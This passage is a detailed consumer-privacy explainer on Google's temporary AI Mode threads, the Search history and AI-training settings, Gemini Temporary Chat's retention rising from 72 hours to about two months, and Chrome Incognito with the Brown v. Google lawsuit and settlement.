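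Hagar used his own software and no Google model, so these numbers do not carry over to AI Mode either. His design could understate the effect in a real search product because he kept the search results fixed, whereas AI Mode writes its own searches, which personal context might also influence. It could also overstate the effect because he inserted the memory into every question, while Google says it selects only relevant material.

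### When a personalized answer is better

Personalization can save Maya time because the best answer to her coat question depends on her. It can do the same for someone with an allergy who is choosing a restaurant, or someone who needs a train that meets a particular flight. The public evidence for this benefit is limited and consists largely of Google's own examples.

Other questions should have the same answer whoever asks. A drug's side effects do not depend on the reader's opinion of the drug company, and a person who asks whether they treated a friend badly needs an honest judgement more than one tailored to them. The studies give good reason to ask such questions without stored context, although the size of the effect in AI Mode is unknown. Someone asking about side effects in a temporary thread still needs to mention their age and other medicines, because AI Mode will not find these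 details in an old email.

A temporary thread cannot remove an opinion that the user puts in the question. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which models agreed more readily when the user's view was part of the original question than when the user objected afterwards. A plain account of what happened is therefore a better test than "Was I right to cancel?" A user can also put the same neutral question to an ordinary thread and a temporary one and compare the answers. Asking more than once in each makes the comparison more reliable, since a model's answers also vary by chance.

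## Account-wide settings for search history and AI training

A temporary thread covers only one conversation in AI Mode, and the user must remember to open it. Google also saves the places a signed-in user views in Maps if their history is on, so someone who asks about a clinic in a temporary thread and then looks it up in Maps will still have the clinic saved to their account. Account-wide settings instead change what the account saves, or what Google may do with it, for every search. Google reorganized these settings in June 2026 and announced another setting on 30 November, 13 days after it launched temporary threads.

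### The settings that replaced Web and App Activity

Until June, Web and App Activity controlled whether Google saved a person's searches, and Search Personalization controlled whether Google tailored results to that person. For Search, Google replaced these with Search Services History, which controls saving, and Personalized Recommendations, which controls tailoring, according to Google's *Get started with Search Services History & Personalized Recommendations*. Both new settings cover Search, Maps, Shopping, Flights, Hotels, Translate and News.

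Web and App Activity still applies to some other Google services. Chrome, YouTube, Google Assistant and the Gemini app each save history under their own settings. Euronews (2026) reported that Google had explicitly excluded Google Photos from the new policy.

When Personalized Recommendations is on, Google can use a person's profile, search history and saved activity from other Google sites and apps. Someone who often searches for tennis will see tennis results ranked higher and more tennis stories in their news feed. If Google doesn't know where the person is, it can use the general area of their past searches. Turning this setting off changes what a person sees, but Google still saves their searches and can train AI models on them.

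Android Authority's *Google is giving you more control over search history and personalization* (2026) reported the plan on 27 May. Google rolled out the new menus gradually, and the first users saw them in early June. Google's *History and Personalization in Search services for Workspace for Education users* gives November as the start for school and university accounts.

Google didn't ask people to choose again. It set the new controls according to their earlier choices, and did the same for a new option called Save Media:

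| Earlier choice | Search Services History | Personalized Recommendations | Save Media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and App Activity and Search Personalization both on | On | On | On |
| Web and App Activity on, Search Personalization off | On | Off | On |
| Both off | Off | Off | Off |

People in the middle row had already told Google they did not want personalized results, but Google began saving the photos and recordings they used in searches unless they turned off the new option.

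### Save Media

The Save Media checkbox in Search Services History covers images, files, audio and video. These include photos taken with Google Lens, which searches by image, and recordings of voice searches, spoken conversations in Search Live and speaking practice in Translate. In its June email to users, reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, Google said it would use saved media to improve its services and technologies, including AI models.

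Reports differ on how much of this was new. TechRadar's *Google is finally letting you keep your Search History* dates the whole link between search history and AI training to June. But in *Changes to Google Privacy Policies*, Lauren Weinstein (2026), who runs the PRIVACY Forum mailing list, identified only the media as new and believed that Google had previously saved search history without the accompanying images. The email supports this narrower reading, because Google wrote that it would use saved media "like" search history, which suggests that its use of the history was already established.

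The addition matters because a photo or recording can contain things the user never meant to ask about. A picture of a lamp, uploaded to find out who sells it, may also show a child or a letter with an address on it. Silva (2026) similarly argues in *Google's 'New Era for AI Search' May Threaten Democracy* that voice and image searches in AI Mode reveal different aspects of a person's life from typed ones.

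Users can uncheck the box and keep the rest of their history. This stops Google from saving new media, but it doesn't erase what Google has already saved. Fox News reports that Google may keep using the older files to improve its technologies until the user deletes them. Google has promised to ask permission before it shares anyone's media with outside reviewers to improve its models, but it makes no such promise about typed questions and AI answers.

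### What Google may do with saved history

Besides using saved history for personalization, ads and human review, Google may use it to fix faults, develop new products or comply with a legal demand. Google may also use it to train generative AI models, which is the use that caused the dispute. Google can keep the training data, disconnected from the user's account, for up to four years.

That period is separate from the auto-delete setting, which NDTV Profit's *Your Google Searches Are Training AI* says users can set to 3, 18 or 36 months. If someone chooses three months and asks about a rash on 1 December 2026, Google will delete the question from their account around the beginning of March 2027. If Google has copied it into its training data by then, the copy could last until December 2030. Google does not specify when the four years start. If they start when it makes the copy, the copy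 could last longer.

The four-year limit applies only to data selected for training. BGR's *Google Is Saving Every Image And Audio File You Use To Search* wrongly applies it to everything Google collects through Save Media. Media that stays in the account follows the auto-delete setting, so it may remain there for much longer than four years if the user has chosen to keep their history indefinitely.

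Disconnecting the data makes it harder for a reviewer to learn who asked a question, but it probably also makes it harder for Google to find the copy if that person later wants it deleted. Even if Google deleted the copy, a model trained on it would remain. PCQuest's *Google gives users more control over how AI learns* points out that deleting an entry from a history is technically different from reversing its influence on a model.

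### What continues when history is off

When Search Services History is off, Google no longer saves new searches to the account or trains generative models on them, apart from feedback. It may still use recent searches "temporarily" to make results more relevant, but does not say for how long.

Google also continues to collect data that it does not associate with the account. The difference between "not saved to your account" and "not collected" mattered in a US trial over the data Google collected from people who had switched off Web and App Activity.

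When a user turns the setting off, Google offers two choices, "Turn off" and "Turn off and delete activity". Choosing "Turn off" protects only future searches. History already in the account stays there until the user or auto-delete removes it, and Google can keep using it.

### Objections to the June change

Weinstein objected on 4 June, within days of the first notices, calling the email about Save Media "a BIG deal" and pointing to its statement that Google would turn the option on for anyone who already had Web and App Activity on.

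Google told people about the change by email and, according to BGR, through a pop-up that appeared when they used a search tool on an Android phone. To refuse from the pop-up, a user had to select "Manage Settings" and scroll to the bottom of the next screen. According to Ynet's *גוגל משתמשת בחיפושים שלכם כדי לאמן AI*, WIRED reported in June that the emails mentioned AI training only near the end.

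Punto Informatico's *Google fa retromarcia* reports that two US non-profit groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for digital rights, and the Consumer Federation of America, objected that Google had left users to do all the work of protecting their personal data. Users who did nothing contributed their photos and recordings. Research published shortly before the change suggests that many people would have struggled to work out how to opt out. EPIC's *AI firms use same deceptive opt-out tactics as data brokers* (2026) cites a study by the privacy group, which found that Google, Meta and OpenAI did not clearly link to their data-sharing opt-out forms from their home pages or privacy policies. The study did not examine the Search settings specifically.

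In Google's defence, it gave notice, provided a checkbox and left Save Media off for people who had turned their history off. The disagreement is mostly about whether leaving Web and App Activity on counts as agreeing to the new use. Many people chose that setting, or accepted it as the default, when the history held mainly text and its obvious purpose was to help them find old searches. That hardly seems like a decision about training AI on their photos. Google could have left Save Media off for everyone and asked people to turn it on, though far fewer would probably have done so.

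On 26 August 2026 Migliaccio & Rathod, a US consumer protection law firm, began investigating whether Google trained models on people's images, files and recordings without their understanding or clear consent. It is considering claims over privacy violations and unfair or deceptive business practices. As a private firm, it can sue on behalf of clients, but it can't fine Google or order it to change its policy. TechRadar calls this "a consumer protection investigation", which could wrongly suggest that a regulator is involved.

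### The training control announced on 30 November

Under the June settings, users still had to turn off their whole history to keep their typed searches out of AI training, which meant they could no longer look up old searches or resume AI Mode threads.

On 30 November 2026, Google published a brief announcement titled *We're rolling out a new model training control for Search Services History*. Google promised a setting that lets people keep their history on while opting out of having their future activity in Search services used to train generative AI models.

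Google gave no reason for the change. Punto Informatico suspects that the criticism and the law firm's investigation played a part, which the timing makes plausible. Engadget's *Google is adding a new way to opt out* also describes the move as a step back from the June policy. But Ynet notes that Google had recently announced a similar option for the Gemini app, so the Search control may be part of a wider change in how the company handles training data.

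Training remains on unless the user turns it off, so people who don't know about the setting will keep contributing their searches. Turning it off affects only future activity. Google has not promised to remove older searches from its training data or to stop selecting more of them from a user's existing history. TechRadar advises people to delete any old searches they don't want Google to use, although this may not remove copies Google has already made.

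The control also does not stop Google from collecting and saving searches, which it can still use for recommendations, ads and security. Google may continue to have people review searches for safety, since the announcement covers only training. Google does not say whether submitting feedback on an answer would override the opt-out, as feedback does for people who turn history off.

TechRadar probably misread Google when it wrote that the control covers only Search, Maps and Shopping. Google names those three as examples of its Search services, and NDTV Profit lists all seven services.

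The rollout will take months, and Google has given no date for any country. In the meantime, users could easily mistake another setting for the new one. On 1 December, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Lets You Opt Out Of AI Training For Google Search History* reported a new checkbox in some accounts and took it to be the control Google had announced. But the checkbox is labelled "Allow review of saved media to help improve Google AI", and the text below it refers only to media. It looks more like the permission Google promised to seek before sharing photos and recordings with outside reviewers. Someone who unchecks it may therefore still be contributing their typed searches to AI training.

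### Three choices for one user

Daniel is renovating his kitchen and has kept one AI Mode thread going for six weeks, with measurements, photos and prices. He has also fallen behind on his mortgage and wants to ask what the bank can do. He doesn't want his family to see that question, and he would prefer that Google not train AI models on any of this. The table compares his options, assuming his account has the new training control.

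| | Temporary thread | History off | History on, training off |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | One AI Mode conversation | All new activity in Search services | All new activity in Search services |
| Can he return to the conversation later? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the conversation shape later recommendations? | No | Not through saved history, though Google may briefly use recent searches | Yes, if Personalized Recommendations is on |
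| Does Google train on it? | No, except for feedback or safety reasons | No, except for feedback | No, but Google has not described any exceptions |
| How long does Google keep it? | Up to 24 hours, apart from data outside the account | Google gives no period for data outside the account | Until Daniel or auto-delete removes it |
| What happens to his older history? | Nothing | It stays unless he deletes it | It stays, and Google may still train on it |

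A temporary thread suits the mortgage question. Daniel will lose the answer when he closes the thread unless he copies it, and he has to describe his finances from scratch because AI Mode has no information about him. He also has to be careful afterwards, because if he searches for "mortgage arrears adviser near me" in ordinary Google Search, that search will go into his history and may show up as a suggestion when someone else uses his account.

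Turning history off would also keep that second search out of Daniel's history, along with any directions to the adviser's office that he looks up in Maps. But he could no longer go back to his kitchen renovation thread in AI Mode, and Google's recommendations would become less useful. This choice makes most sense for someone who rarely looks at old searches, or who asks so many sensitive questions that they would eventually forget to open a temporary thread.

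Keeping history on with training off lets Daniel continue the renovation thread and keeps his new measurements and photos out of AI training. The same assurance doesn't apply to the first six weeks of the thread, because he wrote them before he opted out. The mortgage question would have very little privacy, because Google would save it with everything else and anyone with access to his account could read it.

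Daniel can keep history on with training off for the kitchen and open a temporary thread for the mortgage. Until the training control reaches his account, he can uncheck Save Media, which should keep new photos out of AI training while leaving the text of his thread in place. Google could still train on that text. To keep new messages out of training, he would have to turn history off, and he should first copy anything he needs from the renovation thread.

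## Temporary Chat in the Gemini app: from 72 hours to two months

The Gemini app, whose settings are separate from Search's, has offered Temporary Chat since August 2025. At first, Google promised to keep those chats for no more than 72 hours. In mid-November 2026, at about the time it launched temporary threads in AI Mode, Google extended the period to about two months.

### The launch in August 2025

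Google announced Temporary Chat on 13 August 2025, together with a feature, on by default, that lets Gemini learn from a person's past chats. Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* suggested using temporary chats for private questions and for ideas outside a person's usual style. In *New Temporary Chats in Gemini stops Google remembering everything* (2025), BetaNews suspected that Google was using the privacy feature to slip in the news that Gemini would now remember everything else.

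Google promised that temporary chats would not appear in the user's recent chats or activity record, and that it would not use them to personalize Gemini or train AI models. Google would keep each chat for up to 72 hours to respond to the user and process any feedback.

Google's 72-hour retention period predates Temporary Chat. TechRadar's *From chatterbox to archive*, published shortly after Google renamed its chatbot Gemini in February 2024, reported that Google kept chats for up to 72 hours when a user turned off the activity setting. Temporary Chat let users get the same treatment for a single conversation.

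Users started a temporary chat by selecting a button beside "New chat" in the app's side menu. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* (2025) compared this to opening Google Search in an Incognito window. The comparison is loose because users had to be signed in, one of the launch limits listed in TestingCatalog's *Google rolls out Temporary Chat in Gemini and new personalisation controls*. They also could not use Gems (customized versions of Gemini) or any connected app that needed the activity setting on.

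Work and school accounts did not have the feature at first. By June 2026, Google was giving administrators of work accounts a setting to allow or block it, according to its announcement, *Control whether your users can have temporary chats and delete conversations* (2026).

### The announcement in November 2026

Google announced the extension in a three-paragraph post, *We're updating controls in the Gemini app*. The first paragraph is about a new way to opt out of AI training. In the second, Google says that if people turn off a new setting called History, it will save their future chats for "around two months".

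Google mentioned neither Temporary Chat nor the earlier 72-hour period in the post, so readers who didn't already know the old figure could not tell that the period had grown. Clubic's *Gemini gardera vos chats temporaires deux mois au lieu de 72 h* reports that TechCrunch, a technology news site, found the old figure in an archived copy of Google's privacy page from 12 November, so Google was still promising 72 hours less than a week before the news came out.

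Clubic and Exame's *Gemini vai guardar conversas temporárias por dois meses* (2026), which both refer to Google's privacy page, report that the longer period covers temporary chats as well as chats with History off. This fits Google's earlier practice of treating the two kinds of chat as one category with one period, as it did in its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and the answers published with it, a page known as the Gemini Apps Privacy Hub. The Hub's text of 26 October still gave that period as 72 hours.

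The new period is about 20 times as long. If someone has one temporary chat a day, Google's servers will hold about 60 of them at any moment, up from about three under the old rule. A security breach or legal demand could therefore expose two months of that person's private questions instead of three days' worth.

The change applies only to future chats, and Google planned to roll it out worldwide over several weeks. Google tied the longer period to the new History setting, so it probably applies to users who see that setting in the app. Google's November post does not mention work and school accounts, which have separate terms, so it is less clear whether the change affects them. Google also gave a 72-hour period for those accounts when conversation history was off.

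### Whether temporary chats stay linked to the account

Google wrote in the October text of the Hub that it kept temporary chats "with your account". Gerke reports that they will stay linked to the account during the longer period too.

Google holds a record that ties each temporary chat to a named person. Many users probably assume otherwise, and a writer for Android Authority told readers that temporary chats don't get associated with the account at all. The mistake is understandable, because the chat disappears from every list the user can open. Google says it processes Gemini data to comply with legal requests from governments, and such a request could name an account and ask for its temporary chats.

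### Separate settings for history and training

Until November, one setting, Keep Activity, controlled both history and training, so users could not opt out of training without also giving up their history. According to the Hub's August text, when the setting was on, Google saved users' chats and used them to train generative AI models.

A paid subscription did not exempt users' chats from model training. The anoni.net community's *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) describes a discussion about Google training on paid subscribers' chats, which began on 4 November on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Google did not distinguish between free and paid plans in its help pages.

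The update splits Keep Activity into two settings. The first, History, controls whether Google saves chats where the user can find them, by default for 18 months. The second controls whether Google may train on them, much like the control Google later announced for Search. People who had Keep Activity off will start with both new settings off. People who had it on will keep their history and can decide about training separately. It is unclear from the reports whether the training setting will start on for them, so Clubic sensibly advises checking both settings once the update arrives.

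*Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* (McNeal, 2026) followed Google's order and led with the opt-out, while most of the European and Brazilian coverage led with the two-month retention period. Which change matters more depends on the reader's settings. People who keep their history can now refuse training without losing old chats. People who had turned Keep Activity off to avoid training can now turn History on and leave training off. But for people who still want no history, the main effect of the update is that Google keeps their chats 20 times as long, because Google already wasn't training on those chats unless they sent feedback.

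These people can't refuse the longer storage. Exame found no setting that shortens the two months, and ID.nl's *Gemini bewaart je gesprekken straks 2 maanden, ook als je geschiedenis uitstaat* points out that users now have more control over training but less over storage. With History on, the shortest automatic deletion period is three months. A user could turn History on, turn training off and delete each chat by hand, but ID.nl warns that this may not remove everything Google stores separately. A chat deleted this way may not leave Google's servers any sooner than a temporary one.

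### Google's argument about abuse

Google gave a general reason for the change in its post, saying that AI systems are getting smarter and need more safety and security measures. When TechCrunch asked what had prompted the change, Google at first only referred back to the post.

Dotekomanie's *Google si vaše „dočasné“ chaty z Gemini nechá dva měsíce* (2026) summarizes a fuller explanation that a spokesperson gave later. The spokesperson said that Gemini can do more than before, so people have more ways to misuse it, and that three days is too short to detect, report and investigate the more complex cases. The spokesperson added that Google would use the stored chats only for safety, not for training or improving products.

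The argument is strongest for abuse that is discovered late. If a fraudster used temporary chats to write messages to an elderly man, and the man's daughter reported the fraud two weeks later, Google would probably have had nothing left to examine under the 72-hour rule. Someone could also divide a harmful project into small, innocent-looking requests spread over a month. An investigator could recognize the pattern only by seeing the requests together and knowing that they came from one account, which would also explain why Google keeps the link to the account.

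But the Hub already allowed Google to keep some data longer for security and to prevent fraud and abuse. If its systems flagged a chat on the first day, Google could presumably keep that chat and let the others expire. The new rule matters only for abuse that nobody notices within three days. To catch it, Google stores every temporary chat longer, though almost all of them are presumably harmless.

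Whether that is a reasonable trade depends on how often Google discovers abuse after the third day. The reports give no figures on this and no example of an investigation that failed because the chats had been deleted. It is also unclear why Google needs about two months when OpenAI and Anthropic, which face similar misuse, normally keep such chats for 30 days.

Google had also cited safety in an earlier dispute over Gemini's access to phone apps, when it justified the 72 hours partly by the need to "maintain its safety and security", according to HotHardware's *Google Responds To Privacy Concern Backlash About Gemini AI Data Collection*. Google evidently thought three days was enough then. The spokesperson says Gemini has changed since, which is true, but that does not establish how much more time Google needs.

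### What "only for safety" leaves open

The spokesperson's assurance is narrower than Google's post, which says Google also uses the stored chats to answer the user and process feedback. Answering does not require storing chats for two months, since, according to the Hub, Gemini uses only the last 24 hours of a chat as context.

The promise not to train on temporary chats is firm, and nothing in the reports suggests that Google breaks it. However, two passages in the October text of the Hub make its limits unclear. Google wrote that a user's Gemini settings do not control whether it uses chats to create anonymized data for improving its services. It also listed updating "safety classifiers and model filters" among its uses of Gemini data. A safety classifier is software that recognizes harmful requests or answers, and it is usually a trained model itself. Neither passage mentions temporary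 chats, so Google may exclude them from both uses, but it would help if Google said so.

People may also read temporary chats. In October Google wrote that human reviewers help it protect the company, its users and the public even when someone uses a temporary chat or has Keep Activity off. This seems to conflict with Google's statement to Engadget in the earlier dispute that chats with the activity setting off "are not being reviewed or used to improve AI models". Both statements can be true if Google meant only that nobody reviewed the chats *to improve models*, but many users would have understood that nobody read them at all.

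Exame reports that Google did not answer when asked whether the longer period changes who can read the chats. Even if the rules for reviewers stay the same, a reviewer who opens a case in the sixth week can now find a conversation that would previously have disappeared after three days.

Google may keep a temporary chat for much longer than two months if a person has reviewed it. According to the Hub, Google keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, with no exception listed for chats that people reviewed for safety.

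### What a rating can send to Google

Feedback is the easiest way for a user to extend the life of a conversation by accident. The October text of the Hub sets out what Google collects when someone with Keep Activity off submits feedback on an answer:

- the feedback itself
- context for it, including the last 24 hours of the person's chats
- anything those chats contain, such as uploaded files and data from connected apps

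Specially trained teams review this material, and Google may use it to improve its products and machine-learning technologies. Google keeps it for up to three years, disconnected from the account. According to Clubic, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down is enough to trigger the collection.

Suppose Priya has her history turned off. At 9 a.m. she uploads a letter from a hospital and asks Gemini to explain it. At 8 p.m. she asks for a pasta sauce without tomatoes and gives the recipe a thumbs-up. Google describes the context as the last 24 hours of her "chats", in the plural, so her rating may also send Google the hospital letter. Even after Google disconnects the letter from her account, it presumably still has her name on it. If she had waited until 10 a.m. the next day to rate the recipe, the letter would have fallen outside the 24 hours.

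The rule has a reasonable purpose. If a user reports that Gemini gave dangerous advice, a reviewer may need the earlier messages to understand how it happened. But a reviewer rarely needs a document from another chat to investigate a complaint about this one, and few people would expect to share a day of conversations by giving a thumbs-up.

It is less clear what happens when someone rates an answer in a temporary chat. At launch, Google said it kept these chats partly to process feedback. But the Hub describes the 24-hour collection only for people with Keep Activity off, and says, without exception, that Google does not train on temporary chats. Until Google reconciles these statements, it is safer for a user with something private to discuss not to rate answers in that chat or any other on the same day.

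### Two similar icons with different rules

Temporary threads and Temporary Chat share an icon design, so a user could easily assume that the same rules apply to both. The table compares them using Google's statements and press reports about each product.

| | Temporary Chat in the Gemini app | Temporary thread in AI Mode |
|---|---|---|
| How long Google normally keeps it | About two months | 24 hours |
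| Is it linked to the account? | Yes | No, according to Google |
| Does Google train AI models on it? | No | No, except for feedback or safety reasons |
| What can a rating send? | Unclear; with history off, the last 24 hours of chats | Probably the latest question and its results |
| May people review it for safety? | Yes | Google has not said |
| Does Google use it for ads? | No | Google has not said |

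The Gemini app is better than AI Mode on advertising. Google says in the Hub that it does not use Gemini chats to show people ads, and it promises to tell users clearly if that changes. It has made no equally clear statement about temporary threads. AI Mode is much better on storage.

If someone whose account has the new rule asks about a debt in both products on 1 December 2026, the AI Mode copy should be gone by about 2 December, while the Gemini copy will last until about the start of February 2027. If a reviewer examines the Gemini chat, Google may keep it until late 2029. AI Mode is the safer choice for retention when a question needs only an answer from the web.

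### Possible reasons for the difference

Google has not explained why it keeps temporary threads in AI Mode for a day but temporary chats in the Gemini app for two months. It has given reasons only for the Gemini period, and some of them explain the difference better than others.

Google's main stated reason for the change is Gemini's growing abilities. The Hub describes an assistant that can browse websites, make phone calls, shop and operate Android apps on the user's behalf. Google warns that Gemini can make mistakes, such as unexpectedly buying something or sharing data with a third party. A temporary thread in AI Mode cannot use connected apps, so it has less scope to cause such harm. A record of what Gemini did could also help settle a dispute over a purchase the user notices only on next month's bank statement, although Google has not offered that as a reason.

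This explanation fits chats with History off better than temporary chats. HotHardware reported that users could let Gemini work with Phone, Messages and WhatsApp even with the activity setting off. Temporary chats were more restricted at launch, when they could not use connected apps that needed the setting on. Google may have since relaxed that limit. If it has not, temporary chats may have a two-month period mainly because Google applies the same rule to them as to chats with History off, which can do more.

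Gemini's ability to write is a weaker explanation, because a fraudster can also ask AI Mode for a convincing letter, and the resulting fraud would take just as long to come to light. If three days is too short to investigate it in the Gemini app, one day should be too short in AI Mode. Two possible reasons for AI Mode's shorter period, both guesses, are that Google relies on its safety exception to keep suspicious threads for longer, or that it sees much less abuse in a product people use mainly to look things up.

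Google has also cited possible system failures, according to Exame and Clubic. But it gave the same reason for the 72-hour period, and the reports contain no evidence of a change in recovery time that would explain keeping chats 20 times as long.

Google may not have coordinated the two policies. The Gemini app has its own privacy notice and settings and has had a fixed retention period since at least early 2024, while temporary threads are new and belong to Search. If the policies weren't coordinated, Google could later bring the periods closer together by shortening Gemini's or lengthening AI Mode's. It changed the Gemini period after more than two and a half years with a short post and no way to opt out, and the 24-hour period in AI Mode is stated on a help page that Google can also revise.

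## Chrome's Incognito mode and the lawsuits over Google's data collection

Several journalists compared temporary threads to Incognito, the private browsing mode in Google's Chrome browser. Business Today called them "Incognito like" in a headline, and Punto Informatico wrote that Google had brought the same idea to AI Mode. Both features keep activity out of a history, but Incognito works in the browser, while temporary threads work in Google's own service. Google has spent more than six years in court over data it collected from people who used private browsing or had turned off Web and App Activity, the older account setting for search history.

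### What Incognito does and does not hide

When a user closes an Incognito session, Chrome discards its browsing history, temporary files and cookies, but downloaded files stay on the computer. Cookies are small files that a website stores in the browser to recognize it later. They keep working while the session is open, so IDM's *Private browsing* advises people to close the window often.

Like a temporary thread, Incognito does not hide the user from the websites they visit or from the network operator. If someone signs in to a Google account in an Incognito window, Google can identify them and save their searches as usual.

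According to SiliconANGLE (2024), Google added a statement in December 2023 to the notice shown when an Incognito window opens. It says that Incognito does not change how websites and the services they use collect data, "including Google". The earlier notice lacked those last two words, an omission that became central to the first lawsuit.

### AI Mode in an Incognito window

When a person uses AI Mode in an Incognito window without signing in, the browser does not send Google the cookies that identify their account. It normally does send them when a person opens a temporary thread in a signed-in browser, so Google itself has to separate the conversation from the account. Google has not explained how it does this, and users have to trust that it does.

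| | Incognito window, signed out | Temporary thread, signed-in browser |
|---|---|---|
| Browser history | Chrome discards it when the session ends | Chrome may keep the address of the AI Mode page and of any site the user opens |
| Cookies from those sites | Chrome deletes them when the session ends | They stay in the browser |
| Link to the Google account | None through sign-in, though Google still sees the internet address | Google says the session is detached |
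| How long Google keeps the question | Google's page on search history gives no period | 24 hours, apart from data outside the account |
| Training of AI models | The same page makes no promise to signed-out users | No, except for feedback or safety reasons |

Google suggests Incognito as one way for signed-out users to avoid customized results and ads. A new Incognito session has no cookies from earlier searches, but questions asked in the same session could still influence each other.

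Incognito is better for hiding a search from someone who shares the computer, while a temporary thread has clearer limits on what Google does with its copy of the search. A user could combine them by signing in to Google in an Incognito window and opening a temporary thread there. Chrome would discard its record of the visit, and Google's 24-hour limit would apply to the thread.

### How people misread private browsing notices

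Many people overestimate how much private browsing protects them, and the browsers' own notices can make this worse. *Your Secrets Are Safe* (Wu, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) tested this in an online experiment with 460 participants. Each participant saw one of 13 notices, which were the desktop and mobile versions from six popular browsers plus a control, and then answered questions about what would happen in 20 browsing situations.

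Science News Explores' *Incognito browsing is not as private as most people think* reports that more than half of a study's participants thought Google would keep no record of their searches if they logged in to a Google account in a private window. About a quarter thought private browsing hid their internet address, and some expected it to block viruses or advertisements. Certain notices made people more likely to be wrong about targeted ads and about tracking by employers, internet providers and governments. The researchers criticized vague promises such as the Opera browser's "your secrets are safe", which gave their paper its title.

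The experiment measured what people believed after reading a notice, not what they did in a private window, and it predates Google's current Incognito notice by more than five years. *Evaluating the End-User Experience of Private Browsing Mode* (Abu-Salma and colleagues, 2018) studied why people misunderstand private browsing, partly through interviews, but had only 20 participants.

No comparable experiment on temporary AI chats appears to have been published. People could make the same mistakes with them, especially if they think of a temporary thread as another kind of Incognito. They could also make different mistakes, because someone typing a question to Google presumably knows that Google receives it, whereas few visitors to a news site would know that Google may receive data about the visit.

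### Brown v. Google: the claim and the defence

On 2 June 2020, five Google account holders led by Chasom Brown sued Google in federal court in California. They accused it of collecting data about people's private browsing without consent since June 2016. Their case concerned visits to other companies' websites, not searches on Google. The court later certified two classes, one for Incognito users and one for people using private modes in Safari, Edge and Internet Explorer. Both classes included only people who were not logged in to their Google account in that browser.

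The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Google's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2023) explains how the data reached Google, which Google and the plaintiffs agreed on. When someone opens a web page, the browser sends the site a request with the page's address, the user's internet address and details of the device. If the site uses Google Analytics or Google's advertising tools, Google's code makes the browser send Google a second message containing the same information. This also happens in Incognito. More than 70% of websites used Google Analytics.

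A web page's address alone can reveal what someone searched for. In the plaintiffs' example, a reader searched the Washington Post's site for news about Russia's war in Ukraine, and the page's address contained the search terms. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers compared this information to the contents of a letter rather than the name and address on the envelope.

Google mainly argued that users had agreed to the collection. Its Privacy Policy described how it collects data through other companies' sites, and Google argued that the policy covered every browsing mode, so it did not have to mention Incognito separately. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Google settles in user data lawsuit*, Google also argued that it had never promised not to collect the data. It denied linking private browsing to people's profiles and said that collecting anonymous data had caused no concrete harm.

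The plaintiffs disputed that the data was anonymous in practice. They had evidence that Google stored private and ordinary browsing data in the same logs and used them to personalize ads. Their technical expert concluded that Google could combine the data to identify a user "with a high probability of success". They also produced internal documents in which Google acknowledged that the name "Incognito" led people to overestimate their protection.

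### The 2023 ruling

Google asked for summary judgment, which would have ended the case without a trial. Gonzalez Rogers refused on 7 August 2023. Google had never explicitly told users that it collected their data in private mode, so she could not rule that they had explicitly agreed to it. A general notice might be enough for some products, but Google had promoted Incognito as more private, so users who accepted data collection in ordinary browsing had not necessarily accepted it in Incognito.

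The judge considered the whole presentation of the feature, including the black screen, the "spy guy" icon and the statement that users could now "browse privately". On that screen, Google warned that websites, an employer or school, and an internet provider might still see the user's activity, but it did not list itself. She thought a reasonable person could conclude that Google would not see the activity.

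Google and the plaintiffs had each commissioned research on what users understood. Google's expert found that most people knew about the data collection, while the plaintiffs' expert found that the great majority of people who looked at the Incognito screen did not expect it. The judge left the conflict to be resolved at trial.

The ruling was a serious setback for Google, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers decided only that the evidence was strong enough for a trial, not that Google had broken the law. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quotes her as writing that Google "did so anyway, collecting, aggregating, and selling" the data, but that sentence in her order summarizes the plaintiffs' complaint, which it cites.

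### The settlement

The plaintiffs and Google settled before trial, reaching an outline agreement on 26 December 2023 and filing the full *Settlement Agreement* on 1 April 2024. *Google will get rid of billions of files as part of settlement* (Liedtke, 2024) reports that the settlement affects more than 136 million people. Google admitted no wrongdoing. ITPro Today's *Google Agrees To Delete Web Browsing Data as It Settles 'Incognito' Lawsuit* quotes a statement in which Google's spokesperson called the case "meritless" and said that the company never associates Incognito data with users.

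Google agreed to rewrite the Incognito screen and its Privacy Policy to make clear that private browsing does not stop data collection, including Google's, but it did not agree to stop collecting the data. The plaintiffs gave up their most ambitious demand, a permanent ban on that collection, in return for accurate notices and limits on stored data.

Google also agreed to delete less than readers might infer from headlines about billions of files. For some logs, it agreed to shorten the retention period and delete anything older. For other data more than nine months old, it agreed to remove only some details, deleting the detailed page address but keeping the site's domain name and "URL parameters", which usually means the part of an address after a question mark. A remaining record could still show that a browser had visited a particular clinic's website.

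Google also agreed to remove four "detection bits", markers in its logs that could help it infer that someone was using Incognito.

The cookie terms cover third-party cookies. These come from a company other than the site the user is visiting and can let that company recognize a browser across many sites. After the lawsuit began in 2020, Google started blocking them by default in Incognito. It agreed to keep the blocking function for five years after final court approval, with some room for changes. Blocking them makes it harder to connect visits to different sites, but does not stop the second message to Google.

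On 1 May 2026, Dinzeo (2026) reported in *US federal court braces for flood of 96,000 Google Incognito damages claims* that Gonzalez Rogers was ready to give the settlement final approval but had not yet done so. Google did not have to complete the deletion before approval, so the deadline had still not arrived more than two years after the headlines.

### Claims for individual damages

Class members receive no money under the settlement. In December 2022 the court had refused to let the plaintiffs seek damages as a class, because some users might have known about the collection and accepted it by continuing to browse, and the judge would have had to examine that for each person. The five named plaintiffs agreed to have the size of their own payments decided in confidential arbitration, and the other class members kept the right to sue individually.

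Many users sued Google. Communications Litigation Today's *Law Firm in Google Privacy Action Files Multiple State Suits* (2024) reported more than 180 complaints that April. Daily Journal later reported 2,296 lawsuits in California's state courts, with more than 370,000 plaintiffs.

In April 2026 Google began moving cases to federal court. Bloomberg Law's *Google Seeks Relief From ‘Incognito Mode’ Suits in Federal Court* (2026) reports that the company moved nearly 50 in two days and indicated that nearly 1,900 more could follow, covering over 96,000 people in total. It is unclear why this number is so much lower than the earlier one. According to Dinzeo, the cases were heading to federal court because the plaintiffs had added a claim under wiretap law.

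### Rodriguez v. Google

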